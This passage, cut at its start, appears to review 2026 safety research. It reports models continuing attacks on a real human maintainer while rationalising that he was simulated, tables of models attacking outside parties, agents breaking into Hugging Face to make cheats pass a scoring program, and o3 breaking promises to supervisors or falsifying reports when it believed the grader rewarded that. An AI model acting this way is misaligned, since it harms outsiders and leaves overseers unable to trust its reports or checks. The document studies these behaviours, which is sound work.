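The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. With samples this small, the true rate could be as low as 86% without the prohibition and as high as 31% with it, but the difference is still far too large to be chance.

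This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that the model lacked information about the maintainer, but it doesn't prove that the model fully recognized that the maintainer was real when it acted. A model may reach one conclusion when asked directly and another while working on a task. In simulations with all 16 additions, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it answered "simulated" more often as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this.

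Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the behavior as motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches conclusions that let it continue with its task. They identified 15 invalid arguments that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers have such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

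The researchers also point out that every invalid argument favored continuing. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The maintainer really was a person, so continuing was the wrong answer, and a model that reasoned badly without any motive would also make most of its visible mistakes in arguing for the wrong answer. A fairer test would include cases where the target is simulated and the model could finish its task only by treating the target as real. In those cases, motivated reasoning predicts that the model will wrongly argue that the target is real.

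The gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the question they are asked. Six of seven models often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. Part of the inconsistency may therefore come from how the models interpret the question about harm.

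The replays start from a run already heading toward an attack, so they test whether information stops the attack, not whether the model would have chosen it. In a broader test, the researchers put eight models in 100 simulated exercises where earlier attempts at the assigned task had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outside party, and the main reason in its reasoning trace when it didn't.

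| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

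GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 behaved identically by this measure but gave different reasons. If those reasons are accurate, an easier exercise without the practical barriers should lead GPT-5.5 to attack more often and leave Opus 5.5's behavior unchanged. Running that exercise would be a better test than assuming the reasons are accurate, since removing statements about self-preservation hardly affected blackmail in earlier experiments.

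Anthropic's newer models may have attacked less often because training made them less willing to, or because they recognized that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its reasoning traces, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in an exercise it believed was real, although its actions broke the rules of this one either way.

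### Reading the motives of many agents

In another incident that July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' reasoning and messages for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not query the main model, so they had to infer its motives largely from records.

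METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers to their tasks. The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats. Agents that wanted only the answers would have had little reason to continue, so those extra days of work distinguish the two hypotheses better than a large number of steps that fit both.

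Agents that read the same messages provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents, because one agent's idea can spread to all the others. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a technology website, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, and that 700 took part in the attack. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so some of the records are unreliable.

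Several goals could also explain the agents' interest in the scoring program. They may have wanted a high score for its own sake. They may have wanted to complete their assigned tasks and treated the score as the definition of completion. Or they may have feared that the program would reject answers they had obtained by an unintended route. To tell these goals apart, a researcher would have to change what the agents believed about the program and observe what they did next.

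### Giving a model opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, developed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

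The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and research papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want. Neither set showed a model acting on this information, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

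Both copies then faced the same situation. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, but the model needed that tool to finish its programming task. The researchers measured how often each copy broke the promise. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
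|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues had first tried changing the belief about only one party, and this failed. A model that learns that the grader prefers a certain style may infer that users prefer it too, and then adopt the style to please the users. Giving the grader and another party opposite preferences removes this explanation. Take a feature such as double quotation marks in program code. Let $r_1$ be the share of the model's programs that have the feature when the grader prefers it and the other party prefers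 the alternative, and let $r_2$ be the share when these preferences are reversed. The gap is the difference in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers measured this gap for three harmless choices of programming style in 14 evaluations. The gap rose during o3's training when the conflict involved the grader, but changed little when it was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too. The rise was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some realistic agent tasks.

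To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The test identified the right party in nearly all cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome its original preferences. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On short problems, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

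The results apply to the fine-tuned copies, and the researchers have to assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. There are signs that the documents had other effects, because both sets made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. The evidence about training comes from one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The researchers found that models didn't reliably recall the implanted beliefs in more complex environments, so the method may work less well on long runs. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, not as a general trait.

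The test also can't show why a model follows the grader. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, and another might seek it only to keep developers from changing its other goals. Both do what the grader rewards while its scores are used in training. To tell them apart, a researcher could try to convince the model that the scores no longer change it. A model that values approval for its own sake would still try to please the grader, while the other would have no reason to.
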